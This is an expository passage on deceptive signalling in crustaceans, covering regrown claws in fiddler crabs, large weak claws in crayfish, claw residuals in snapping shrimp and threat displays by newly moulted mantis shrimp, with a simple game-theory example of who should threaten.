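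That conclusion is firmer for closing force than for pull resistance. Males with regrown claws resist pulling as well as other males with claws of the same length, so a regrown claw does not exaggerate this ability. At most, it is a less precise guide to it, and even that is uncertain. Among males of equal body size, each extra millimetre of claw went with about 16% more closing force in original claws and about 10% more in regrown ones. Only the first figure differs significantly from zero, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

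To study fights, Lailvaux and colleagues caught burrow owners, released them at least a metre away and followed them to their next encounter. They counted an encounter as a fight only if the claws touched. Residents won most fights, but less often when their own claw was regrown:

| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights | Wins for the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 98 | 92 (94%) |
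| Original | Regrown | 44 | 38 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 34 | 24 (71%) |

A regrown claw did not seem to handicap an intruder. Intruders with regrown claws beat 14% of the residents they fought, while intruders with original claws beat 6% of residents that also had original claws. This difference could be due to chance. Residents with regrown claws, however, lost 29% of their fights against intruders with original claws, compared with 6% for residents with original claws.

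Lailvaux and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that intruders can choose their opponents and residents can't. An intruder can pass by residents that look too strong and challenge one whose claw is about as long as his own. If the intruder's claw is regrown, he may well have the larger body, which may make up for his weak pinch. Body size accounts for over 95% of the variation in the size of original claws but less than 70% for regrown ones, and large males in particular tend to have regrown claws that are small for their bodies. A resident must fight whoever challenges him or lose the burrow, so he will sometimes face a male he would have avoided as an intruder.

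The 44 males that Reaney and colleagues relocated fit this account, because those with regrown claws usually took burrows that no male was defending. The ones that did fight had presumably picked opponents they could beat. The Japanese population provides more direct evidence, because males with regrown claws there had larger bodies and longer claws, on average, than the males with original claws that they fought.

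Intruders test residents' bluffs without suspecting them, because a crab that wants a burrow has to challenge somebody anyway. In the earlier models, by contrast, animals probe because some threats are false. About a third of the residents near Darwin faced at least one intruder within half an hour, so a bluff can fail regularly even if no rival ever learns to recognise it.

### When the claws lock

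Muramatsu and Koga recorded in more detail how males fight with a weak claw. Fights in *U. lactea* have up to three stages: the claws touch, they lock, and one male tries to fling the other. The risk of injury rises at each stage. The 138 fights they recorded involved 139 males, 29 of which (21%) had regrown claws.

Locking is easier when both males have the large claw on the same side, so a male with a weak claw should do better against an opponent whose large claw is on the other side. The two males had their large claws on the same side in 63% of fights between males with original claws, but in 40% of fights where at least one male had a regrown claw. Males with regrown claws may have avoided same-side opponents, males with original claws may have sought them out, or both may have happened.

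Fights also tended to end earlier when one claw was regrown. Of the 73 decided fights between two original claws, 37 reached the locking stage and 17 of those went on to flinging. Of the 36 decided fights between an original and a regrown claw, 14 reached locking but only 2 went on to flinging. The overall difference falls just short of statistical significance. Muramatsu and Koga take it as a sign that males with regrown claws act aggressively at first and then give up when the claws lock. In one fight, the resident's regrown claw was 4.5 millimetres longer than the intruder's claw. When the intruder pinched it, the resident tried to shake himself free and gave up his burrow.

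The males with regrown claws won 15 of the 36 fights, and in 13 of these they had the longer claw. Muramatsu and Koga estimate from a statistical model that a male with a regrown claw has a 29% chance of beating a male with an original claw of the same length. His chance rises to 50% if his claw is 2.1 millimetres longer and 69% if it is 4 millimetres longer. Extra length helps him partly because it makes him look stronger and partly because males with longer claws generally have larger bodies.

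Males with original claws won the other 21 fights, nine of them against a longer claw. In the most lopsided case, a male with a 17.2-millimetre original claw faced a neighbour whose regrown claw measured nearly 24.6 millimetres. The neighbour fled just before the claws locked.

Muramatsu and Koga call this persistence a counter-bluff. In their view, males with original claws cannot identify bluffers, so they treat every long claw as possibly weak. Similarly, Hurd's shopkeepers cannot spot a counterfeit $20 bill, so they give a little less for all of them. Honest signallers suffer in the crabs' case too, because a male whose long claw is strong will face opponents that might otherwise have left.

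The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Males with shorter claws also won 16 (22%) of the other 72 fights for which the team had both claw lengths, and in all but one of those 72 both claws were original. Males may persist against longer claws for reasons unrelated to bluffing, such as the value of the burrow. But the weak claw seems to affect who wins, since males with original claws won 9 of their 22 fights (41%) against males with longer regrown claws.

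Males with weak claws do not always respond by giving up early. In the sand fiddler crab, McLain and colleagues found that males with regrown claws seldom pinched and usually lost to males with original claws. In *U. annulipes*, how hard such males fight seems to depend on what they stand to lose. *A farewell to arms* (2012) reports that they lost their burrows more often than other males outside the mating period, when a burrow is mainly a shelter, but not during the mating period, when fights escalated further. A male without a burrow in the mating period has little chance of breeding, so even a weak male may do best to fight hard. Like a smaller elephant in musth, he may make up for low fighting ability with resolve.

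### Crowded and sparse mudflats

If opponents expose weak claws by fighting, bluffing should benefit males less where they fight more often. Bywater and Wilson, in *Competition drives the reliability of signalling in the two-toned fiddler crab*, examined this idea in 10 populations along the coast of south-east Queensland. They estimated the biomass of crabs at each site, which reflects the crabs' number and size, and measured the size and closing force of the males' claws.

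Claws were a more reliable guide to strength where biomass was high. In the University of Queensland's *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012), Candice Bywater explained that males in crowded places produce large, strong claws because they are likely to have to fight, while males with few others around produce large but relatively weak claws "because they can get away with it". This would be an example of a receiver-imposed cost, which comes from how opponents respond to a signal rather than from making it.

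A comparison between populations cannot show that fighting caused the difference, since mudflats also differ in food and predators. In Argentina, Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Male *L. uruguayensis* in patches with 70 to 90 crabs per square metre had smaller palms for their claw length than males in patches with 10 to 30. Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure closing force, but a smaller palm holds less muscle. They suggest that more males lose and regrow their claws in crowded patches because shorebirds catch more males there. Crowded crabs may also have less energy for claws because they fight more.

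The mating results from the same patches fit the Queensland explanation better. Males that mated had more robust claws than other males of the same body size in the crowded patches, but not in the sparse ones. The difference was the same whether the pair mated in the male's burrow or on the surface, where females are less choosy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that competition for good burrows is weaker where there are few crabs, so even males with slender claws can get one. A male that mates on the surface also leaves his burrow unguarded, and on a crowded mudflat he may have to fight to get it back.

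Crowding may therefore make a weak claw less useful, because more rivals are there to test it, but it may also make weak claws more common, because more males lose their original claws. Which effect is larger could depend on the local predators.

Bluffers are also hard to count among the Argentine crabs. Ribeiro and colleagues sorted 216 full-sized claws by eye into 108 robust, 15 slender and 93 intermediate. A statistical test for separate groups distinguished newly regrown claws, which are still short, from full-sized ones, but found no gap between robust and slender claws. Sand fiddler crabs show a similar continuum. Even an original claw may become more slender at the next moult if the crab has eaten poorly. In these species, males exaggerate their strength to different degrees, and a figure such as 7% or 44% would depend on how slender a claw had to be to count as a bluff.

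### The best of a bad job?

Reaney and colleagues describe a male with a regrown claw as making the "best of a bad job". He presumably cannot grow an exact copy of the claw he lost, and a weak claw is better than none. On this view, the claw's effect on rivals may be a side benefit that played no part in how regrowth evolved.

The claw can still be a bluff in Searcy and Nowicki's sense, because their definition does not require that the trait evolved to deceive. But the objection does raise the separate question of why males regrow the claw's length before its strength.

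Selection could favour a long, slender regrown claw even if rivals ignored it, because it could help males attract females. Females choose males partly by claw length and are not known to care whether the claw is regrown. McLain and colleagues suggest that regrowing a light claw may let a male resume effective waving sooner than regrowing a stout one would.

Ribeiro and colleagues think that a crab with limited energy could regrow either a long claw with a small palm or a shorter one with a large palm. They expect small males, which have more moults and breeding seasons ahead of them, to restore as much of the claw's strength as they can. Large males have less time left, and a short, strong claw might bring them no mates. If crabs do have both options, selection has favoured length over strength, and the weakness of a regrown claw is not just an unavoidable defect. To find out whether deceiving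 rivals contributed to this, researchers would have to compare how the two kinds of claw perform in contests, separately from their effect on mating. If males with long, weak claws kept more burrows than males that had used the same energy to grow short, strong ones, bluffing would be part of the explanation.

The objection also affects how to interpret the number of bluffers. The standard argument for why threats should collapse assumes that any animal can give the false signal. But a male fiddler crab can get a regrown claw only by losing a better one. He then spends months without a full-sized claw and fights less well afterwards. A male with a sound claw would gain nothing by shedding it to bluff, so success at bluffing cannot by itself make regrown claws more common. Their frequency must depend largely on how often males lose claws to predators, fights and difficult moults. The 44% in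 *U. annulipes* shows that males can keep heeding claws when nearly half are weaker than they look, but receivers might tolerate an even larger share of bluffers.

Disadvantages to the male may still indirectly affect how common regrown claws are. Reaney and colleagues suggest that regrown claws are rarer in *U. mjoebergi* than in *U. annulipes* because they harm a male's mating success more in *U. mjoebergi*, which may have made males of that species more reluctant to drop a claw. This explanation relies on the mating disadvantage near Darwin, which is uncertain.

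## Crayfish and snapping shrimp: claws bigger than their strength

Crayfish have two large front claws, usually about equal in size, and use both to threaten and to fight. In several species, claws of the same size differ widely in strength. Regrowth after the loss of a claw, which explains weak claws in male fiddler crabs, probably explains only part of this difference. A hard shell hides the muscle, so a rival can see how big a claw is but has to risk a pinch to find out how strong it is.

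### Slender crayfish

The slender crayfish (*Cherax dispar*) lives in creeks and swamps on sand islands off south-east Queensland. When two males meet, they whip each other with their antennae and then take turns tapping each other's claws, as Graham (2021) describes in *Honest and Dishonest Communication in Crayfish*. The biologist Michael Angilletta estimated in Live Science's *Crayfish Fake Out Attackers With Large, Weak Claws* that more than 80% of encounters end without combat, because the smaller male backs away, often at once.

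Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007), in *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish*, tested whether the claws that settle these encounters are as strong as they look. They photographed the claws of 32 adult males and combined five dimensions of each claw into one size score. They used metal plates to measure each claw's strongest pinch, much as Lailvaux and colleagues did with fiddler crabs. For both size and strength, they averaged the left and right claws.

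The males then met in a tournament. In each bout, a divider separated two males in a small tank for two minutes. The team then removed the divider and watched the males for ten minutes. A male earned two points for winning a fight, in which the rivals grabbed and pushed each other, and one point if his rival turned and fled without fighting.

Males with larger claws scored higher. Once the team accounted for claw size, strength did not predict a male's score. But strength did seem to matter when males fought. In ten bouts, males with claws of similar size fought, and the winners had significantly stronger claws than the losers. Wilson and colleagues conclude that large claws work more by intimidation than by force, and that a weak male can win by display against a rival that would beat him in a fight.

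Ten fights is a small sample, and the tournament is also harder to interpret because its scoring combines displays and fights. Graham objects that a combined score hides the stage at which claw size matters. The case that claw size settles displays therefore depends partly on how few of the encounters involved physical contact.

### How much a claw's size reveals

Claw size does indicate strength to some extent, despite the word "dishonest" in the paper's title. For the later paper *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ* (2009), Wilson and other colleagues tested 97 males and 60 females of the same species. Claw size accounted for 54% of the variation in how hard males could pinch. A rival would do better by using claw size than by ignoring it, so a male's claw is an honest but rough signal by Searcy and Nowicki's standard.

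The link between claw size and strength is rough enough to leave plenty of room for bluffing. The combined force of a male's two claws averaged 18.2 newtons, about the weight of a 1.9-kilogram object. The published averages and errors imply that an estimate of force based on claw size would typically be wrong by about 11 newtons. Size is least informative among the males that look most dangerous. Angilletta and Wilson (2012) found that force varies more among large claws than among small ones, and that some large claws are weaker than slightly smaller ones. According to *For Crayfish Claws, Size Isn't Everything*, the pattern was the same at different temperatures, which makes it unlikely that the weak males were simply not trying.

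Bywater, Angilletta and Wilson reported in 2008 that claw size is a reliable guide to both strength and dominance in female slender crayfish. The larger data set only partly supports this contrast between the sexes. Claw size accounted for 42% of the variation in females' force, less than in males, but females' force varied much less to begin with. Their claws averaged 3.2 newtons, and a guess based on size would typically be wrong by about 1 newton, or a third of the average, compared with nearly three-fifths for males. A female is therefore less likely than a male to meet a rival whose claws make it look much stronger than it is, but the sexes differ only in degree.

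Wilson and colleagues also removed claw muscle from eight males and eight females and stimulated it electrically. For the same cross-section, male muscle produced about half as much force as female muscle (237 against 460 kilonewtons per square metre). They infer that males invest more in claw size than in muscle quality. This difference between the sexes could not by itself mislead a male about his rivals, however, because a weakness that all males share does not change how they compare with one another. The same is true of the lowered larynxes of stags.

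Regrowth may help explain why some males are weaker than others with claws of the same size. Male slender crayfish often lose claws in fights, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that the males may regrow the shell before the muscle. Graham found that regrown claws of the virile crayfish (*Faxonius virilis*), a North American species, pinched with 40% less force than original claws. It is unclear how much of the variation in strength among slender crayfish comes from regrowth.

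Large claws do have a drawback. In the 2009 study, crayfish darted backwards when touched on the claws, and males with larger claws for their body length swam more slowly. The study suggests that large claws are therefore a handicap that only good males can bear. But a handicap keeps a signal honest only if it harms weak animals more than strong ones. The swimming tests do not show this, since a male's speed was related to claw size but had no clear relation to claw strength.

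### When rivals fight more, or ignore claws

Walter, van Uitregt and Wilson (2011) asked whether fighting limits bluffing in another Australian crayfish, *Cherax destructor*, in *Social control of unreliable signals of strength*. They first measured 56 males and 46 females from a wild population. Claw force varied about equally in both sexes, with a standard deviation of roughly 45% of the average, and claws of similar size differed substantially in strength.

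Walter and colleagues then staged contests between farmed crayfish of the same sex. Males displayed more and fought more than females, and settled more of their contests by fighting than by display. The researchers tested 43 males and 36 females against four opponents each, and again gave a fight twice the weight of a display. Males with larger claws were more dominant, as were males with stronger claws, and males that were strong for their claw size did better than males that were weak for it. Among females, only claw size mattered, so a female with weak claws was as dominant as one with strong claws of the same size.

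Walter and colleagues conclude that fighting keeps males from gaining much by bluffing, while females "routinely" establish dominance with claws that are unreliable signals of strength. The result for males is plausible, but it doesn't show that rivals punish bluffers in particular, as some wasps and sparrows may punish those with false badges. Males fight often, and a weak claw is a disadvantage in a fight whether or not the opponent suspected it was weak.

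The result for females is harder to explain. They settled about as many contests by fighting as by display, and fights counted double, so stronger females should have scored higher if strength decided their fights. Perhaps it did not, or perhaps 36 females were too few to reveal the effect. Claw size is also an unreliable signal of strength in female *C. destructor* but a more reliable one in female *C. dispar*, so the two species do not fit a simple rule that males bluff and females do not.

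Opponents can also limit bluffing by ignoring claws. Graham staged 97 contests between virile crayfish, 43 between males and 54 between females. Claw size explained only 8% of the variation in strength among males and 4% among females. The strongest male pinched with a force of 31 newtons, while other males with claws of similar size pinched with 3.5 to 12.

Virile crayfish seem to disregard claw size. A crayfish was more likely to escalate if it had the larger body, and relative claw size made little difference. In the 49 contests that reached physical contact, body size and claw strength both influenced who won, but body size had about twice the effect. Graham suggests that they judge each other by body size because it predicts the winner better.

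As the theory predicts, rivals respond to claw size in slender crayfish, where it is a moderately good guide to strength, and appear to ignore it in virile crayfish, where it is almost no guide. Two species are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in many other ways. Still, virile crayfish are a useful counterexample to the idea that large, weak claws always deceive rivals.

### Signal residuals

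Hughes (2000), in *Deception with honest signals*, proposed measuring exaggeration in individual animals by the signal residual, which is how far an animal's signal departs from what its quality would justify. In her study of snapping shrimp, this is the difference between a male's claw size and the claw size expected for his body.

Suppose that a biologist measures many male shrimp and finds that the expected length of the large claw is half the body length minus 2 millimetres. These values are invented, as are the three males below:

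| | Body length | Expected claw | Actual claw | Residual | Body length the claw suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male A | 30 mm | 13 mm | 15 mm | +2 mm | 34 mm |
| Male B | 34 mm | 15 mm | 15 mm | 0 mm | 34 mm |
| Male C | 34 mm | 15 mm | 14 mm | −1 mm | 32 mm |

A rival that judged these males by their claws would think A was as large as B and larger than C, although A is the smallest of the three. A's positive residual means that his claw is large for his body size, while C's claw is small for his.

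Some crayfish researchers use a different residual, a claw's actual strength minus the strength expected for its size. The sign is then reversed, so a claw that looks stronger than it is has a negative residual. If claws of a certain size usually pinch with 20 newtons and one pinches with 12, its residual is −8.

Either method starts from the average relationship in the population, so the residuals average zero. The signal can therefore be honest on average while individual males depart from that relationship in both directions. But some animals will also seem to exaggerate in any population where claws vary. Finding them does not show that they benefit from exaggerating, or even that rivals assess their claws.

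Graham tested this point by comparing six North American species. Three live in streams and fight with their claws. The other three spend most of their lives in burrows, which they dig with their claws, and do not fight over territory or threaten each other. If large, weak claws had evolved to deceive rivals, strength should be more closely tied to claw size in the burrowing species. If anything, it was less closely tied. Burrowing males typically departed from the expected strength by 6.8 newtons, and stream-dwelling males by 5.0. Claws can evidently vary in strength for reasons unrelated to signalling, such as accidents of development. *Distinguishing between unreliability and dishonesty* (2021), which presents the same comparison, therefore argues that researchers must observe how animals behave before calling an unreliable claw a dishonest signal.

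### Do animals with oversized claws display more?

Hughes studied the behaviour of male big-clawed snapping shrimp (*Alpheus heterochaelis*), which have one greatly enlarged claw that they hold open as a threat. Body size largely decides who wins contests in this species, and males judge a rival's body size by his open claw. She presented detached claws to males and also staged contests between live males.

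When males faced a superior competitor, those with larger claws for their body size opened them more often, both in tests with detached claws and against live opponents. A male with an oversized claw has more to gain from showing it than another male of the same body size, and he gains most against a rival that would win an accurate comparison. If the display only advertised body size, there would be no obvious reason for males of the same size to differ in how often they used it.

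A male with a large claw might display more readily simply because he has seen more rivals retreat. Whatever the reason, selective display makes displayed claws a less reliable signal than claws across all males. Residuals average zero across all males, but if males with positive residuals display more, the claws that a superior rival sees on display will tend to be larger than their owners' body size predicts. The rival would benefit from discounting them somewhat.

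Contests involving males with larger residuals were long and highly escalated. Hughes takes this as evidence that oversized claws affect how rivals assess each other. A smaller male with an oversized claw may look like an even match, and evenly matched animals tend to have the longest contests. A long contest may give the smaller male a chance to keep something he would otherwise have lost, or it may draw him into a fight he cannot win. The evidence that males display selectively is therefore stronger than the evidence that they benefit from it.

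Arnott and Elwood (2010), in *Signal residuals and hermit crab displays*, found a similar pattern in the common European hermit crab (*Pagurus bernhardus*). Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and fight to take better ones from each other. Crabs with large claws for their body size spent more time presenting them to an opponent.

Contests with more display were more likely to involve grappling but less likely to become shell fights, in which one crab attacks and the other takes the more passive role of defender. Arnott and Elwood suggest that the display may signal aggressive intent and an unwillingness to back off or accept the defender's role. If so, a crab could exaggerate its size while truthfully signalling its resolve, as a bullfrog might when it lowers its pitch.

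Arnott and Elwood also found that the smaller crabs had larger claws for their bodies in contests that became shell fights than in those that did not. This could be because oversized claws confuse opponents about who is bigger, or because small crabs with large claws are more willing to stay and fight.

### A big claw may be useful

A male with a large claw for his body exaggerates his body size but may not exaggerate his fighting ability, because the larger claw might help him fight. In the model by Dashtbali and colleagues, the claw would then count as an honest signal, like an antler, and a larger rival would not be wrong to hesitate. Wilson and colleagues raise the same possibility for crayfish, whose large claws might help them push or be harder for an opponent to grip.

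Studies of other animals show that this can happen. In *Male Weaponry in a Fighting Cricket*, Judge and Bonanno (2008) paired male field crickets that differed in the size of their heads and mouthparts, which they use to fight. They matched rivals for body length in one experiment and body mass in another, and males with proportionately larger weapons won more fights. Among fiddler crabs near Darwin, males whose original claws were long for their bodies also pinched harder.

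In some fig wasps, by contrast, certain males have jaws 50% larger than their body size would predict, yet they fight poorly and suffer more injuries than typical males, according to Graham's account of earlier research. Researchers therefore have to determine for each species whether an oversized weapon is useful.

For snapping shrimp, the main evidence against the objection is that body size largely decides contests, which limits how much an extra-large claw could contribute. The long contests that Hughes observed do not help settle the matter, because they would occur whether larger rivals overestimated small males with big claws or those males really were closer to their rivals in fighting ability.

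The ten fights between slender crayfish do not resolve the objection either, because the rivals had claws of similar size. The fights show that strength matters between such rivals, but not whether a larger claw helps a crayfish fight a rival of equal strength. Among male *C. destructor*, which settled most of their contests by fighting, those with larger claws were still more dominant after Walter and colleagues accounted for strength. Larger claws may have helped those males in fights, or only in the contests that ended with a display.

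Crayfish still provide better evidence of bluffing than shrimp in one respect, because researchers measured how hard their claws pinch. A large claw with a weak pinch exaggerates how hard its owner can pinch. But crayfish also push and try to unbalance each other when they fight, and an animal with a weak pinch may not be weak in other ways. Fiddler crabs with regrown claws pinched weakly but were no easier than other males to drag from a burrow. Measuring how hard crayfish push would show whether those with large, weak claws are bluffing about their fighting ability or only about their pinch.

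## Mantis shrimp: threats from animals that cannot fight

Unlike a crayfish with a large, weak claw, which can still pinch, a mantis shrimp that has just moulted cannot fight at all until its new shell hardens. Yet it threatens intruders more often in this state than at other times, and some intruders leave even though they could easily kill it. This raises the question of why the threat still works when animals that cannot carry it out use it so often. One proposed answer is a mathematical model in which the weakest and strongest animals threaten, while those in between do not.

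### Cavities, clubs and soft shells

Mantis shrimp, or stomatopods, are marine crustaceans. Those in these studies are about five centimetres long and live in ready-made cavities in coral rubble and rock. They hide from predators, eat, mate and brood eggs there. *The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)* (Green, 2018) reports that the number of available cavities is the main limit on the population of *Neogonodactylus bredini*, the species in most of the experiments. (Older papers call it *Gonodactylus bredini*.) Both sexes fight over cavities.

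Mantis shrimp fight with a pair of enlarged front limbs that work as clubs. The animal stores energy in a spring-like part of the limb and releases it all at once, striking with a force that can exceed a thousand times its body weight. Mantis shrimp use these blows to crack snail shells and dismember crabs, so a fight between two of them could be lethal.

A resident often threatens an intruder with a display called the meral spread. It leans out of the cavity, raises the front of its body and spreads its clubs to the sides. This makes it look bigger and exposes a coloured patch, the meral spot, on each limb. According to Green, an animal in this posture is mechanically unable to strike with the clubs it is displaying.

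After a moult, a mantis shrimp's new shell stays soft for four to ten days. During that time its clubs cannot hurt a hard-shelled rival, and it would injure itself by striking. An intruder cannot see this because a soft shell looks like a hard one, as Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons point out in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998). A soft animal also has a lot to lose if it is driven from its cavity, because outside it has neither weapons nor armour against predators.

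### What soft residents do

Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell described the bluff in *Science* in 1983. They let a mantis shrimp settle in a cavity in a 30-centimetre arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder. Some residents had just moulted and others were between moults. Newly moulted residents performed the meral spread in 15 of 17 trials (88%) and hard-shelled residents in only 4 of 19 (21%), according to a student's summary of the experiment (Mykietiak 2010, in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*). The hard-shelled residents tended to attack instead. Whenever an intruder called the bluff, the newly moulted resident fled.

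A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Soft animals gave 15 of the 19 displays in the arena, so a resident that displayed there was more likely to be soft than hard. Soft animals would give a smaller share of the displays on a reef, where most residents are presumably between moults. Suppose one resident in ten is soft at any time, and soft and hard residents display as often as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 residents, the 100 soft ones would give about 88 displays and the 900 hard ones about 189, so nearly a third of all displays would be bluffs. The one in ten is a guess, but bluffs would still make up 18% of displays if only one resident in twenty were soft.

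Adams, then Caldwell's graduate student, went on to watch hundreds of confrontations in Panama, according to a University of Rochester press release. In contests that Adams and Caldwell reported in 1990, intruders were 15% smaller than the resident, the same size or 15% larger. Newly moulted residents bluffed more at smaller intruders, and bluffing helped them defend the cavity.

Soft residents bluff at small intruders probably because small intruders are easier to frighten, since they would be in serious trouble if the resident turned out to be hard. Ease of fighting cannot be the reason, because a soft resident cannot beat even a small intruder. Soft residents commonly abandoned their cavities to much larger intruders without a contest (Sunjian, 1998, *Deception in Stomatopods*).

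Sunjian also writes that newly moulted residents that did not display were much more likely to suffer damage and eviction. This comparison alone would exaggerate how much the display helps, because residents chose whether to display and did so more often when the intruder was small. If small intruders are less persistent, residents that displayed would have kept more cavities even if the display had no effect. A stricter test would compare displaying and non-displaying residents that faced intruders of the same relative size.

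Adams and Caldwell saw no sign that intruders became more sceptical of threats after exposing a bluff. Mantis shrimp can recognise a recent opponent by smell, which might help them remember who had bluffed. But that memory would soon be out of date, because a bluffing resident may be fully armed a week later, and an intruder that still treated it as a bluffer would risk injury.

### When both rivals are armed

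An intruder has more reason to heed a soft resident's display if the same display is informative when a hard-shelled resident gives it. In work first published in 2015, Green and Sheila Patek tested whether it is, using 34 contests between hard-shelled *N. bredini*. They paired animals of the same sex whose lengths differed by no more than 4%, and gave one of each pair three to six hours to settle in an artificial burrow. They expected most pairs to resolve the contest by display and few to strike each other.

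All but one of the 34 pairs exchanged strikes. The meral spread occurred in 18 contests, and 17 of those still escalated. Contests were about as likely to begin with another behavior, such as a strike or a flick of the antennae, as with a meral spread.

The size of the spread limbs was also a poor predictor of how hard the animal could hit. Green and Patek recorded ten strikes from each animal and compared the strongest with the sizes of three limb parts that a rival can see during the display. The best predictor of the three accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in force, far less than claw size does in male slender crayfish.

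A mantis shrimp about to be struck coils its armoured tailplate, the telson, in front of its body like a shield, and 214 of the 227 strikes (94%) landed there. Such blows rarely cause injury when both animals are hard-shelled. Winners hit no harder than losers, but they struck about one more time per contest on average. Green and Patek call this exchange "telson sparring" and compare it to sparring in mammals. It may reveal each animal's persistence or stamina. It may also reveal the rival's size, because the energy that bounces back from a struck telson depends on the size of the animal behind it.

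The rivals in these contests were evenly matched, so the display had little chance to settle anything. Evenly matched rivals are also the most likely to fight in other species, including red deer and cichlids. Caldwell told Live Science he was concerned that the residents had no advantage over the intruders, whereas in his own experiments residents usually won even against rivals of equal size. He suspected that the artificial burrows were unattractive or gave poor protection. He also said that most telson sparring occurs between animals that differ in size, injuries or stage of moult.

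A second set of contests partly resolves these points. Green and Patek staged 35 contests between animals paired at random and gave the residents longer, 8 to 18 hours, to settle in. This time residents had a clear advantage. An intruder had to be about 0.51 grams heavier, roughly half the average body mass, to have an even chance of winning. Contests were also shorter when the winner was heavier. From this and the order in which the animals used different behaviours, Green and Patek concluded that each contestant assesses its rival as well as itself.

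The results show that the meral spread seldom stops an equal rival when both animals are armed. They do not show that bluffing fails, because no animal in either set of contests had moulted in the previous week, but they suggest how a bluff ends. Caldwell told Live Science that rivals quickly discover and exploit any weakness in a mantis shrimp's strike. As in the model of exaggerated signals by Dashtbali and colleagues, the deception can work only until the animals touch. A soft resident has to drive the intruder away before the first blow, which its soft telson would presumably do little to absorb.

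### The coloured spot

The meral spot may carry information beyond limb size. Franklin, Marshall and Lewis (2016), in *Multimodal signals*, studied the spot in *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, a Caribbean relative whose spot looks purple to humans and also reflects ultraviolet light. Among 29 animals, larger individuals had slightly darker spots, but the relationship was too weak for the spot to be a useful guide to size. Brightness had no detectable relation to body condition.

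Franklin and colleagues then painted some residents' spots with sunscreen and sealed it with a mixture of superglue and nail varnish, which cut the ultraviolet reflection by 85%. Intruders facing these residents struck, lunged and displayed at a higher rate and began sooner. The paint had no detectable effect on who won, and residents kept the burrow in 26 of 31 contests. That makes sense if the paint changed how dangerous a resident looked but not how well it could fight. The paint also made the spots about 30% brighter in visible light, so it is unclear which change the intruders noticed.

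In a later experiment, researchers used a very fast laser instead of paint to lighten the spots of live animals (*Stomatopods detect and assess achromatic cues in contests*, 2017). Their opponents again became more aggressive, and the contests were shorter. Lighter spots therefore seem to suggest a weaker opponent. This cue may be accurate, because animals of this species with darker spots strike with a higher impulse, which is the force of the blow added up over its duration. This does not contradict Green and Patek's finding about limb size, because they measured peak force in a different species.

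The spot could therefore make the meral spread partly honest when a hard-shelled animal performs it, but it is less likely to reveal that an animal's shell is soft. Franklin and colleagues think a spot's reflectance probably stays the same from one moult to the next. If so, a dark spot can indicate how hard an animal strikes once its shell has hardened, but not whether the shell is hard at the time of the display.

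Smell might also reveal that a resident has recently moulted. Franklin and colleagues temporarily removed some intruders' sense of smell by dipping their antennae in fresh water. These intruders approached the occupied burrow faster but then behaved less aggressively. Earlier work had shown that mantis shrimp can judge a rival's size and identity by smell. If they could also reliably smell a recent moult, soft residents' displays should rarely have worked.

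### Who should threaten?

A fiddler crab can bluff with a regrown claw only after losing a better one, which limits how many crabs can bluff this way. Nothing comparable limits bluffing with the meral spread. Every mantis shrimp moults, so every individual is sometimes too weak to fight, and any resident can spread its clubs whenever an intruder appears. The standard argument that bluffing should lead opponents to ignore threats therefore seems to apply in full.

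Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons published a model of this problem in 1995. In the model, a resident either threatens or does not, and an intruder then attacks or flees. Strength varies continuously across the population, and each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. If they fight, the stronger one wins. Fighting harms both animals, and it harms weaker animals more.

Displaying does not harm the resident, but a resident that threatens and is then attacked by a stronger intruder suffers additional harm, because threatening has left it more open to injury. Biologists call this a vulnerability cost. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons found that the model always has an evolutionarily stable strategy in which the weakest and strongest residents threaten and those of intermediate strength do not.

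A simplified example, which is not the published model and uses invented numbers, shows why. Strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a resident of strength *s* is stronger than a fraction *s* of intruders. The cavity is worth *V* = 10. If the resident does not threaten, every intruder attacks. The resident beats weaker intruders, though each of these fights reduces its payoff by *k* = 2, and surrenders the cavity to stronger ones without further loss. If the resident threatens, intruders weaker than *t* = 0.6 flee and the rest attack. If the attacker is stronger than the resident, the resident loses the cavity and incurs an additional penalty of *h* = 10.

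For a resident weaker than 0.6, the average gain from threatening, compared with not threatening, is

*V*(*t* − *s*) + *ks* − *h*(1 − *t*)

The threat saves the cavity from intruders with strengths between *s* and *t*, which would otherwise have taken it. It also spares the resident its fights with intruders weaker than itself. But the intruders above *t* still attack, and since all of them are stronger than the resident, it pays the penalty each time. For a resident stronger than 0.6, the gain is

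*kt* − *h*(1 − *s*)

This resident would have beaten every intruder that the threat drives away, so the threat only spares it those fights. It suffers the penalty only when it meets one of the few intruders stronger than itself.

Three residents illustrate the result:

| Resident's strength | Gain from keeping a cavity it would have lost | Gain from avoiding fights | Average penalty | Net gain from threatening |
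|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With these numbers the two formulas simplify to 2 − 8*s* and 10*s* − 8.8, so threatening is worthwhile for residents weaker than 0.25 or stronger than 0.88. The weakest resident runs a large risk of the penalty, but without the threat it would lose the cavity to almost any intruder. The resident in the middle gains much less from the same risk, because it could have beaten most of the intruders that its threat drives away. The strongest resident gains little from threatening, but it seldom meets an intruder that can punish it.

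Adams compared the situation to draw poker, in which a player with a weak hand sometimes does best to raise the stakes. The comparison also fits the animals of intermediate strength that do not threaten. A player with a moderately good hand may win if both players show their cards, and raising may only drive out opponents with worse hands.

In the example, 37% of residents threaten, and about two-thirds of those that threaten are weak. The example assumes that intruders below 0.6 flee, and does not establish whether fleeing would still benefit them when so many threats are bluffs. But it does show that a stable rule for residents can involve a great deal of bluffing.

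### Why the penalty has to depend on losing

Which residents threaten depends on both the size and the timing of the penalty. If intruders keep to the same rule but the penalty is less than 3, every resident gains by threatening, including those of intermediate strength. If the penalty is more than 15, even the weakest residents do better by not threatening, and only strong residents threaten.

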